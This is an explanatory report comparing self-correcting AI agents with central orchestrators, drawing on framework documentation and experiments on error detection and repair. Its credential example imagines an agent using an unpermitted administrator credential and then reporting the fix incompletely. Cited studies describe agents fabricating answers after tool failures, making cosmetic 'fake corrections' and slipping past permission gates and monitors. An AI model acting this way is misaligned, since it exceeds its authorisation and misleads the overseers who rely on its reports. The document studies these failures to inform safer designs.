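# Self-Correcting AI Agents and Central Orchestration: How Their Safety Compares

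## What self-correction tools and central orchestrators are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and run routine computer operations. Some of that work fails, and developers handle the failures in two broad ways. They can give the agent self-correction tools, which are any means of diagnosing or repairing its own failure, from a retry to a change in its instructions or in live systems. Or they can put the agent under a central orchestrator, a controller that assigns work, checks results and decides what follows a failure. The controller can be ordinary code or another model. Many systems mix the two approaches, and which mixture is safest depends on details that tend to be unclear from the names.

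### The loop, the tools and the harness

A language model on its own can only take in text and produce text, so it cannot open a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a model act. Software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model answers without a tool call. Often the main product is the changed files, and the final message only comments on them.

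The harness is the software that runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and keeps the records. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, uses "harness" only for the layer that executes, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "harness" for both, and this broader sense is more useful for questions of safety. A designer can place a control in the harness that works regardless of what text the model produces.

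The main control of this kind is the permission gate, which blocks an action until it is allowed by a rule, a person or a classifier (a model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and suspect). A line in the prompt telling the model to ask before deleting anything is an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. Codex has both instructions in its prompt about when to ask the user for permission and a separate sandbox that limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can touch.

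An agent can also pass part of its task to a subagent, another agent that reports back when it finishes. Hugging Face points out that a subagent, unlike a plain tool, reasons independently and can call further subagents.

### Self-correction tools, ranked by reach

The term "self-correction" covers both a model rereading its own paragraph and a model rebuilding a database. Ranking the tools by reach distinguishes these cases. Reach means how much a repair changes and how long the change lasts.

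In the narrowest form of self-correction, an agent redoes its own output. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, lists the usual methods: criticising intermediate reasoning, checking what a tool returned, rerunning a failed step, and revising an action. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a small example on an airline's website. At step 3 the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at step 5 and by step 8 has reopened the airline's page to resume the search. In the paper's terms, the misplaced "SEA" was an error (an incorrect state of the system) that never became a failure (a deviation from the service that the user required).

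Self-correction can also mean that an agent edits its own instructions, memory or tools. These edits differ from other corrections because they affect later runs too. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a stored record counts only if the agent later uses it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) also includes changes to the underlying model and the architecture of the whole system. Such edits can be hard to undo, even when they improve the agent. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran 600 tasks in which models modified their own prompts, tools or harnesses. They found 197 changes that improved capability but failed a check on whether the system could reverse them from a different later state. Conventional repair methods fixed none of the 197 while the format for describing an undo stayed the same.

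More far-reaching self-correction tools let the agent change systems that other people depend on. The agent may restart a server, delete a corrupted table, rebuild an environment or use a credential to gain access that the task did not give it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Deleting a table scores high on most of these criteria, while rereading a draft scores low on all of them.

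An agent has the widest reach when it can start other agents to help with the repair. Each new agent runs its own loop and may have all the tools above, so more agents work on the failure, and they are further removed from whoever set the task.

A mechanism's reach is only a rough guide to its danger, and sometimes a poor one. Even a simple retry can do harm, such as charging a customer twice for one purchase. Retries in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can cause a subtler problem. When a workflow subagent stalls, the harness restarts it from the same prompt without the stalled attempt's transcript. Any file changes from the stalled attempt remain, so the new attempt starts with altered files and no memory of how they were changed.

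### Central orchestration in code and by a lead model

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code directs the models and tools, from agents, in which a model directs its own process. Central orchestration can take either form, because the controller can be predefined code or a model.

If the controller is code, a programmer has settled the order of steps, the branches and the stopping points beforehand. At run time the code only works out which branch applies. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, write the decision after a failure as

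$$R_t = \pi(S_t, x_t, C_t, B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the work so far, $x_t$ is the observed signal (such as a timeout), $C_t$ is the inferred class of failure, and $B_t$ is the remaining recovery budget, a fixed limit on the attempts, time or money the system may use to repair one failure. The policy $\pi$ returns a recovery action $R_t$: retry, repair, substitute another tool, replan, refresh the retrieved information, escalate, deliver a reduced result, or terminate. A verifier, a check separate from the step that produced the result, then accepts or rejects the repaired work. Although the title says "self-healing", a control layer outside the agent does the healing, so the design is a central orchestrator.

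If the controller is a lead model, no one writes the branches in advance. The lead model breaks up the task, decides turn by turn which subagent gets what, reads the results and judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI calls this the manager pattern. The lead model can respond to failures that no programmer foresaw, but its response is also language model output and can be wrong in all the usual ways.

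Central control is one way to arrange several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish it from three others. Independent systems only pool the outputs of agents that work separately, decentralized systems let peers exchange messages, and hybrid systems combine a hierarchy with communication between peers. They count an agent that reflects on its own work as a single-agent system because everything happens in one loop. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes another arrangement, the handoff, in which one agent transfers control to a specialist. After a handoff, the first agent no longer decides what happens if the specialist fails.

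Mixed forms are common, and they differ in which part of the decision each side keeps:

- In what Anthropic calls the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call produces a result and another criticises it, over and over.
- In Claude Code's dynamic workflows a model writes the controller as a script, which ordinary software then executes. The script holds the loop, the branching and the intermediate results, and a person working at the command line can read it before approving the run, depending on the permission settings.
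- Code can ration a subagent's repairs. If a subagent in one of these workflows has to return data in a set format, it gets five attempts by default, after which the call fails and the script has to deal with that.
- Suresh Babu and Agrawal try cheap local repairs first and keep replanning, or escalation to a stronger model or a person, for failures that local repair cannot fix or that have used up the budget.

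### The older idea of self-managing computers

Engineers wanted computers to repair themselves long before language models could call tools. In 2001, IBM proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) pairs each managed element, such as a database or a printer, with an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge of the system at every step. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K, after the initials. Kephart and Chess expected automation to begin by collecting information for human administrators, then to advise them, and only later to act on lower-level decisions as people came to trust it. They also thought the distinction between manager and managed element might eventually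 disappear, a description that fits a self-correcting agent. MAPE-K as drawn, with its separate manager, is closer to a central orchestrator. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, gave a warning that still applies: healing must not harm the system further, for instance by introducing new bugs or losing vital settings.

### Four measures of comparison

Reliability is the easiest of the four to quantify. Suresh Babu and Agrawal use three rates. Task success is the share of all runs that end correctly. Recovery success is the share of detected failures that the system repairs. The silent failure rate is the share of completed outputs that are wrong with no error raised. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 12 raise an error, of which the system repairs 8 and gives up on 4, and another 6 return wrong results without raising an error. Task success is 90%, recovery success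 is 8 in 12, and the silent failure rate is 6 in 96. Now suppose that a more persistent agent produces plausible wrong answers for the last 4 instead of giving up. The silent failure rate rises to 10 in 100, which is worse for most users, but task success is still 90%.

Auditability is the quality of the audit trail, the record an outsider can use to reconstruct what was done, which agent did it and why. The reasons are the hardest part to reconstruct, because a list of commands shows that an agent deleted a file but may not show why. The traces that Suresh Babu and Agrawal propose therefore include the failure signal, the inferred cause, the chosen repair, the verifier's answer and the budget spent, as well as the tool calls.

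Scope creep occurs when an agent extends its task to systems, data or powers that the person who set the task did not intend. It is hard to measure because people rarely write down everything they do not intend.

At a human checkpoint, work stops until a person has reviewed it. A permission gate is a human checkpoint only if a person, rather than a rule or a classifier, grants permission. The two approaches should be compared on whether their checkpoints keep working. A checkpoint fails if the system finds a way around it or if the reviewer keeps clicking "approve" without looking.

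### A credential that does not match

To see how the arrangements differ, suppose a company runs a nightly job that copies the day's orders into a reporting database. One afternoon, an administrator changes the password for the job's account but forgets to update the job's settings file. At 2 a.m., the job fails to log in to the database.

In the first case, a self-correcting agent with broad access reads the refusal, tries again and gets the same answer. It opens the settings file, sees that the file is older than the last password change and correctly concludes that the stored password is out of date. It then finds an administrator's credential in an old deployment script, uses it to reset the account's password, writes the new password into the settings file and reruns the job, which finishes at ten past two. The agent decided every step. Nobody permitted it to use the administrator's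 credential; it could do so because the script was readable and the credential worked. The harness has logged each command, but the agent's closing message may mention only that it fixed a password mismatch. If a billing program shares that account, its next login will fail, and whoever investigates will not know to check this job.

A coded controller handles the same failed login by matching the error against a list. Its rule is to wait a minute, try once more, then stop and page the engineer on call. The controller classifies the error more than it diagnoses it, so the engineer has to find the actual cause, and does so at seven. The programmer chose and authorized the single retry months earlier by writing the rule, while the engineer authorizes the actual repair by making it. The controller's log shows the error, the rule, both attempts and the page, and the report is five hours late.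 A coded controller can also take drastic action without any diagnosis. If the programmer had written "after a failed login, rebuild the database from the last backup", the controller would have done exactly that. Published designs leave the handling of failed logins fairly open. Suresh Babu and Agrawal include authentication errors among the failures that a controller can observe, but their list of matching repairs has no entry for them, and they leave restrictions on authorization to each deployment.

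Under a lead model, the subagent running the job reports the refusal to the lead model, which sends a second subagent to inspect the settings file and learns that the password is stale. Two or three agents are therefore involved in the diagnosis. The lead model then decides whether to page the engineer or assign a subagent with wider access to reset the password. The idea of an orchestrator doesn't specify who must permit the reset. If the harness treats the lead model's instruction as approval, the lead model has approved its own plan, and the outcome is much the same as with the lone agent. The record is also harder to read, because the reason for the reset is in one transcript and the reset is in another.

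If the lone agent's harness also required a person to approve any use of a credential other than the job's own, the agent would still diagnose the fault and propose the same reset. It would then wait for approval, and the engineer would wake up to a request with the cause already identified. The agent would still make the repair, but a person would decide whether to allow it.

Designers can therefore decide separately what corrects an agent's errors and what permits its actions. They can let an agent correct all its own errors without letting it approve any of its own actions, or build a central orchestrator that approves all its own actions. This matters when interpreting evidence, because an orchestrated system may behave well due to a permission check that a self-correcting agent could also have had. Claude Code separates correction from permission. According to Anthropic, tool calls by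 agents in a workflow go through the same permission checks as any other call in the session. In the mode where a classifier reviews actions, text that a script passes to a subagent does not count as a request from the user, so a controller cannot give its subagents the user's authority just by instructing them.

A gate also covers only the actions that someone has set it up to check. The Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and Bolin notes that tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. In the credential case, such a sandbox could block the agent's access to the old deployment script but still let it reset the password through a separately supplied database tool.

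## How published frameworks divide repair between agent and controller

The companies that build agent frameworks publish documentation, engineering posts and advice to customers, which are good evidence of what the builders intend and how the software should behave by default. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because a manual can describe a permission gate that nobody has tested on dangerous cases, and it can't show whether a particular customer has switched the gate on. Still, a reader can usually learn from these documents who detects a failure, who chooses the repair, what state survives a crash, and where a person can stop the work.

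Four current frameworks differ on all of these. Managed Agents, a service that Anthropic described in April 2026, runs customers' agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. In Claude Code's agent teams, several sessions of that coding agent work together, with one as the lead. With LangGraph, a library from LangChain, developers write a system as a graph. Each node is a step, which may or may not call a model, and the edges set the order of the steps. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for running agents inside developers' own applications.

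### Who detects a failure and who chooses the repair

In the first design of Managed Agents, a single container (an isolated environment on a server) held the harness, the record of the session and the sandbox, where the model runs code and edits files. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, this made failures hard to diagnose because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data.

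Anthropic then separated the three parts. The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool. When the container fails, the harness catches the failure as a tool error and passes it to Claude. If Claude decides to retry, the system builds a new container from a standard recipe. So code detects the failure and the model chooses the repair. The model may have little information for that choice, because the error alone doesn't show whether an action in progress, such as a payment, went through.

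LangGraph keeps both jobs in code. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes three mechanisms, applied in order. A timeout can limit the length of each attempt to run a node. If the attempt times out or raises another error, a retry policy determines whether the node runs again. When no retries remain, an error-handling function that the developer wrote for that node can change the stored state and send the run to a different node. Without this function, the error passes upward and normally ends the run.

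LangGraph's default settings make it possible to predict when it will retry. The standard policy allows three attempts in all, with waits of about half a second and one second between them. It skips retries for many errors that usually indicate a bug in the program. With popular web libraries, it retries only when the server reports an error on its own side. If the nightly job with the outdated password had reached its database through such a library, LangGraph would have gone straight to the handler, because a refused login counts as the client's error.

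This kind of code detects a failure only if it raises an error or times out. If a node returns a wrong answer in the right format, LangGraph treats it as a success unless the developer adds a verifier. A handler can also record a repair that never happened. In one of LangChain's samples, one node reserves stock and the next fails to charge the customer. The handler then writes a status beginning with "compensated" and moves on to the final step, but nothing in the sample releases the stock. This is a toy example, but LangGraph would accept the same false status in a real system.

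Responsibility is more spread out in Claude Code's agent teams. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead that hands out tasks, but teammates can also claim tasks from a shared list and message each other directly. In Kim and colleagues' terms, such a team is a hybrid system rather than a purely central one. If a failed request to the model's API ends a teammate's turn, the lead gets a notice with the error text. For most other failures, the lead depends on what the teammate reports.

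Anthropic acknowledges that teammates may stop at an error instead of recovering, or finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks any tasks that depend on it. The lead may also decide that the team has finished while tasks remain open. Anthropic advises the user to step in when these failures occur, for example by giving new instructions or starting a replacement. For stricter control, developers can attach a hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to mark a task complete and can block it from doing so. A hook that ran the test suite would be a coded verifier inside a system otherwise directed by models.

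In OpenAI's SDK, a runner calls the model, executes its tool calls, follows any handoff and stops at a final answer. OpenAI's *Running agents* distinguishes failures, such as tool errors or reaching the limit on turns, from planned pauses for approval, and tells developers to handle each deliberately. The SDK's automatic checks, called guardrails, don't cover every agent in a chain of handoffs. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a request goes from a front-desk agent to a billing agent to a refunds agent, neither kind checks the billing agent.

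OpenAI recommends putting checks next to the tools that create side effects. This is good advice for any arrangement, because the checks then apply to every call, whichever agent makes it and whether it is ordinary work or a repair.

An older Anthropic research system, described in 2025, included a more lasting kind of repair. In it, a lead agent sent out subagents to search in parallel. Anthropic's engineers also built an agent to test tools. When given a tool with a faulty description, this agent tried the tool dozens of times and rewrote the description so that later agents would avoid the same mistakes. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This shows that self-correction can speed up later runs, but not that it makes them more accurate.

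Managed Agents has a more general version of this idea, called "Dreaming". Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and revises the agent's stored memories so that the agent stops repeating mistakes. Customers have good reason to review these edits more carefully than they would an ordinary retry.

### What survives a crash

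Recovery from a crash depends on what the system has stored outside the part that failed. In the first version of Managed Agents, the whole session was lost if the container failed. The session is now a log stored outside both the harness and the container, and the harness adds events to it during the run. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

The log is also an audit trail. Anthropic describes it as a record of every model call, tool call and result, from which a customer can reconstruct the whole run. The container's files are more easily lost than the log. Anthropic saves the container's state when a session goes idle, so a container that dies mid-job may come back without its latest edits. The agent would then have a record of changes that no longer exist. A restarted Claude Code workflow subagent has the opposite problem, because its earlier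 changes remain but it has no record of making them.

OpenAI made a similar separation the same month. In *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), the harness is separate from the container where model-written code runs, and the SDK can restore the agent's state in a new container from the last checkpoint. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* adds that the harness can keep audit logs, human review and recovery state outside any one container, if the developer sets it up that way. In its newer hosted service, the Agents API, OpenAI manages recovery itself.

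LangGraph saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the system's state, after each step. If several nodes run in parallel and one fails, the others don't have to run again. LangChain's *Checkpointers* lists three settings that determine how much state survives a crash. In "sync" mode, LangGraph writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes the checkpoint while the next step runs, with a small risk of losing it in a crash. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run ends or pauses. This is fastest for long runs, but a crash partway through leaves no intermediate state to recover or inspect.

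LangGraph also lets developers replay a run from an earlier checkpoint. It skips the nodes before the checkpoint and runs the later ones again, including their model calls and API requests, so the model may answer differently and a request may take effect twice. For workflows that need to resume safely, LangChain tells developers to wrap random operations and side effects in tasks, whose stored results LangGraph can reuse. Developers must therefore identify every operation that needs this protection.

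Agent teams preserve the least. The shared task list stays on disk, but resuming a session doesn't restore teammates that were running in the lead's terminal, as they do by default. The lead may then try to message teammates that no longer exist. Anthropic labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default, so these limitations may be temporary.

### Where a person can stop the work

LangGraph has the most explicit stopping points of the four. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes a function that a developer can call anywhere in a node. When the function is called, LangGraph saves the state and waits indefinitely for an answer. If a node that deletes records begins with this call, the run stops there every time, regardless of the model's output.

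Error-recovery code can accidentally disable this human checkpoint. LangGraph pauses by raising a special exception, the same kind of signal that programs use for errors. Programmers often wrap risky code in a block that catches all exceptions and carries on. If the interrupt call is inside such a block, the pause never takes effect and the node continues without approval. LangGraph's own retry policies and error handlers let the pause through, so the risk comes from code that developers write themselves.

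Resuming after a pause can also repeat actions, because the node restarts from its beginning and reruns anything placed before the interrupt. LangChain warns against a node that creates an audit record and then asks for approval, because each resumption would add a duplicate.

In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run pauses and returns the pending calls with a state that the developer can store. This works even if the call comes from an agent deep inside the workflow. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to make the decision. Its sample code, which is only meant to demonstrate the mechanics, prints a notice that approval is required and then immediately approves the call. A developer who copied it unchanged would have a system that approves every such call without review.

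In agent teams, permission prompts from teammates appear in the lead's session for the user to answer. A teammate can't answer for the user or get around a refusal by passing the action to another teammate. But teammates mostly inherit the lead's permission settings, so turning off permission checks for the lead turns them off for the whole team. Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance when the prompts become a nuisance. We would need usage data to know how carefully people answer the remaining prompts.

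*Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how plan approval worked in Claude Code's agent teams in February. A teammate could be required to work in read-only mode until the lead approved its plan. The lead could send the plan back for revision, and users could give the lead criteria, such as rejecting any plan that modified the database schema. According to the documentation as of October, Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead's review, so users can no longer rely on the lead to reject risky plans. The teammate's edits and commands still go through permission prompts, so the user can still block them.

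Once the team feature is on, a subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, even if the user didn't ask for a team, and Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm the launch. Teammates cannot start their own teams. Osmani considers this restriction deliberate, partly to prevent runaway costs and the loss of human oversight.

As Anthropic describes repair in Managed Agents, Claude sees the error and decides whether to retry, without involving a person. The company lists permission policies among the service's features, so customers can presumably require approval for some actions. It gives more detail on limiting what a repair can reach. Credentials for outside services stay in a vault, and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf, so code in the sandbox never handles them. Anthropic chose this over relying on narrowly scoped credentials because that would assume Claude won't find a way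 to do much with limited access. In the example of the nightly job, the agent couldn't take an administrator's credential from the vault, but it could still read one left in an old deployment script if that script was among its files.

### The argument for removing controllers

Controllers often compensate for a model's weaknesses and can become unnecessary when the model improves. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Engineers added context resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets were no longer needed.

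Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole layers of orchestration. In comparisons across several companies' deployments, a single agent with "skills" (instructions and resources that it loads when needed) frequently produced better results than a design with subagents, and was often cheaper and faster. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service, which slowed responses and made it hard to keep a consistent style. Many proposed designs have a classifier, a fixed reasoning pipeline and an orchestrator on top. Anthropic often responds that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm output guardrails would cover most of the need. It also suspects that companies often create a subagent for each department simply because they are organised that way.

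The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, have also argued for single agents. They point out that handoffs lose context and that fixed roles are too rigid for tasks that don't divide up as expected. Both problems affect repair. The agent that made a mistake has the full history of how it got there, whereas a replacement may have only a short summary. A testing agent that isn't allowed to edit code can find a bug but must explain it to another agent to get it fixed.

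These are good reasons to doubt that adding agents makes a system more reliable, and controlled comparisons have since measured some of the drawbacks of coordination. The comparisons are weaker evidence about safety. Anthropic's covers quality, cost and speed, and a design could do better on all three but leave a worse audit trail. Anthropic also still recommends subagents for verification and for "modular permissioning", which means giving different agents different access. If a developer merges a read-only subagent into an agent that can write to the database, the read-only restriction is lost unless the harness enforces it another way.

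The advice is also mainly about removing planners, routers and specialist agents, and it keeps the "firm output guardrails". It is therefore a stronger argument against using a model as the controller than against coded limits on what an agent may do. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends having one agent do a task and another check it, so that no agent is the only judge of its own work. It also recommends expanding an agent's autonomy for each type of task only after repeated successes.

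### The argument for coded controllers and their main weakness

A coded controller makes the same decision whenever it is given the same state and error. An auditor can read the rule in advance, and a tester can trigger the error to see what happens. If a model chooses the repair, it may respond differently to the same failure next time, so testers can only estimate how often it chooses well. Code can also set the points where work stops for a person, which is hard to guarantee if a model decides when to ask.

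Both advantages apply only to decisions that pass through the code. A LangGraph developer might put an approval step before the node that deletes records. If an earlier node contains an agent with unrestricted command-line access, the agent can delete the records itself, and the run may never reach the approval step. The graph controls the order of the nodes but not what an agent does within one, so the tools still need their own gates.

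The main weakness of a central controller is that it can be a single point of failure. For example, when its original container failed, Anthropic lost the state of every environment the model was working in. The lead in an agent team is similar because no teammate can take over from it. The usual solution is to store the state elsewhere so that a new controller can continue the work, as Managed Agents does. This doesn't entirely remove the dependence on one component, because the new controller still needs the stored log.

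A spare controller also doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong, because it will apply the same rule. This consistency makes the rule easy to test, but it also means that a mistake in the rule will repeat in every affected run until somebody changes it. A lone self-correcting agent has the same weakness, though less predictably, because a single faulty judgment can affect its diagnosis, repair and final report.

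The consequences of a controller failure matter as much as its frequency. In LangGraph, if an error handler itself raises an error, the system acts as though the node had no handler, which normally stops the run. For sensitive cybersecurity tools, OpenAI recommends that the system "fail closed", so that an action doesn't go ahead if its reviewer is unavailable. This halts work more often, but it will usually be worth it for deletions, payments and changes to credentials, because a delayed job is easier to put right than an unauthorized repair.

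### The four frameworks compared

| Framework | Who detects a failure | Who chooses the repair | What survives a crash | Where a person can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | The harness catches a dead container as a tool error | Claude decides whether to retry; the service restarts a failed harness | The session log; recent file changes may not | At actions that the customer's permission policies cover |
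| Claude Code agent teams | Teammates report to the lead; hooks can check finished tasks | Teammates, the lead or the user | The task list, but not teammates running in the lead's terminal | At permission prompts, unless the user has turned them off; the user can also interrupt a teammate |
| LangGraph | Code, through errors and timeouts | Retry policies and error handlers that the developer sets | Checkpoints, depending on the durability setting | Wherever the developer has placed an interrupt |
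| OpenAI Agents SDK | The runner, tools and guardrails | The active agent or the developer's application | Saved run state and container snapshots, if the developer stores them | At tools marked as needing approval, if a person makes the decision |

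## Experiments on whether agents can detect and repair their own errors

Experiments are needed to measure how often repairs work, because framework documentation only describes which component chooses them. Researchers usually plant an error or break a tool on purpose, then watch what the agent does. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Detection matters most for the choice between an agent and a controller, because an agent that hasn't noticed an error has no reason to use its repair tools.

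### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. The models answered a question, criticised the answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones because they couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning.

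Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the answer key to end the loop as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense test. But this setup prevents a model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and gives it another guess whenever it is wrong. These figures come from obsolete models and are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between review with and without outside information still matters.

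A model may leave an error alone because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional loss of accuracy when the error appears to be the model's own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

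Tsui measured models' "blind spot", the percentage by which their accuracy falls when they seem to have made an error themselves rather than the user. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. For example, a model has a blind spot of 65% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but only 28% of the time when the model seems to have made it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data with many examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

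Planted errors probably make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. An orchestrator that checks a model's work with another copy of the same model may therefore miss most of these errors too.

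Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, moved a wrong claim, word for word, from an agent's own thoughts to a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one of these moves made the agent significantly more likely to name and reject the claim, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Moving the claim didn't make the final answers more accurate, because agents often worked out the right figure without mentioning the wrong one. Naming the error still matters, because an agent that silently works around a false claim leaves it unchallenged in the audit trail.

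More recent results suggest that reasoning models handle some errors much better than others. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model doubts a step that looks fine. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models and appeared consistently in reasoning models, but reactive correction was still the main way models recovered from errors.

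In *TuringSpace* (2026), reasoning models tried to solve interactive puzzles. They corrected a wrong belief about the puzzle in only 6.5% of the attempts studied, almost always after the screen showed that they could no longer win. Longer reasoning also came with more fabricated observations, which appeared in 58% of the attempts with the shortest reasoning and 85% of those with the longest.

Pointing out an error may not be enough to get a model to fix it. *FoE* (2026) inserted messages telling reasoning models that they had made a mistake. When the mistake was in a model's first solution, the model made a real correction 67.1% of the time. In later solutions to the same problem, 64.2% of the responses were "fake corrections", which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic. The small open models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026)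 failed mainly at noticing errors, but even when they knew where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Better models don't necessarily fix a larger share of their own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that strong models no longer make the easy mistakes. Self-correction also depends on the task, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the evidence on unaided self-correction as mixed.

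### What error messages and failed tests add

Deployed agents usually get some outside feedback. The industrial repair agent in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) runs tests on its changes. If one fails, the agent receives details such as a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program broke. The test therefore detects the error, and the trace often helps the agent locate it.

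When models repair their code, the benefit seems to come from new information produced by running it rather than from a second look at it. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small coding models received their failed code, the results of running it, both, neither, or placebo text in a matching format. The improvement came from the counterexample produced by running the code, such as an input that gave the wrong output.

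A test that an agent writes can also mislead it. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this may repair the code for non-empty lists and then test only those, so the repair passes even though the bug remains.

Tao and colleagues therefore had a separate agent write the test, and their harness prevented the repairing agent from changing it. Without these tests, the repairing agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs in a benchmark of real software bugs. Poor tests from an untrained copy of the same model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%. When both agents were trained for their roles, they fixed 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the trained repairing agent alone, though the full system also used more computation. Separating the agents doesn't remove every shared mistake,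 because both can misread the bug report in the same way.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke one tool call per run across 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so they probably noticed wrong values less than 58.8% of the time. Telling the agents to check every result made no measurable difference. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often. This comparison covers only three pairs of models, and the study counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

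*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how such failures affect an agent's final answer, using four agents on a real file system with faulty tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Across all four agents, 38.3% of runs with truncated data ended in a fabricated answer. When the system refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that fabrication depended mostly on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. None of the nine production prompts it examined included instructions for handling a tool failure.

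Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with code that compared the figures in the agent's answer with the tool outputs. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped much less with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It ran only after a visible error, and a total computed from half a table matches the half that the agent received. An earlier version used a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

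Agents can respond badly even to a clear error message. The right response may be to retry (the server is busy), to change the request (a required field is empty) or to stop and tell the user (the agent lacks permission). Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that after a temporary error, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. They then had the software that runs the model restate the error in a new user message, with a sentence of advice. On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It gave no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. The models received advice on what to do, so the gains don't show that they diagnosed errors better.

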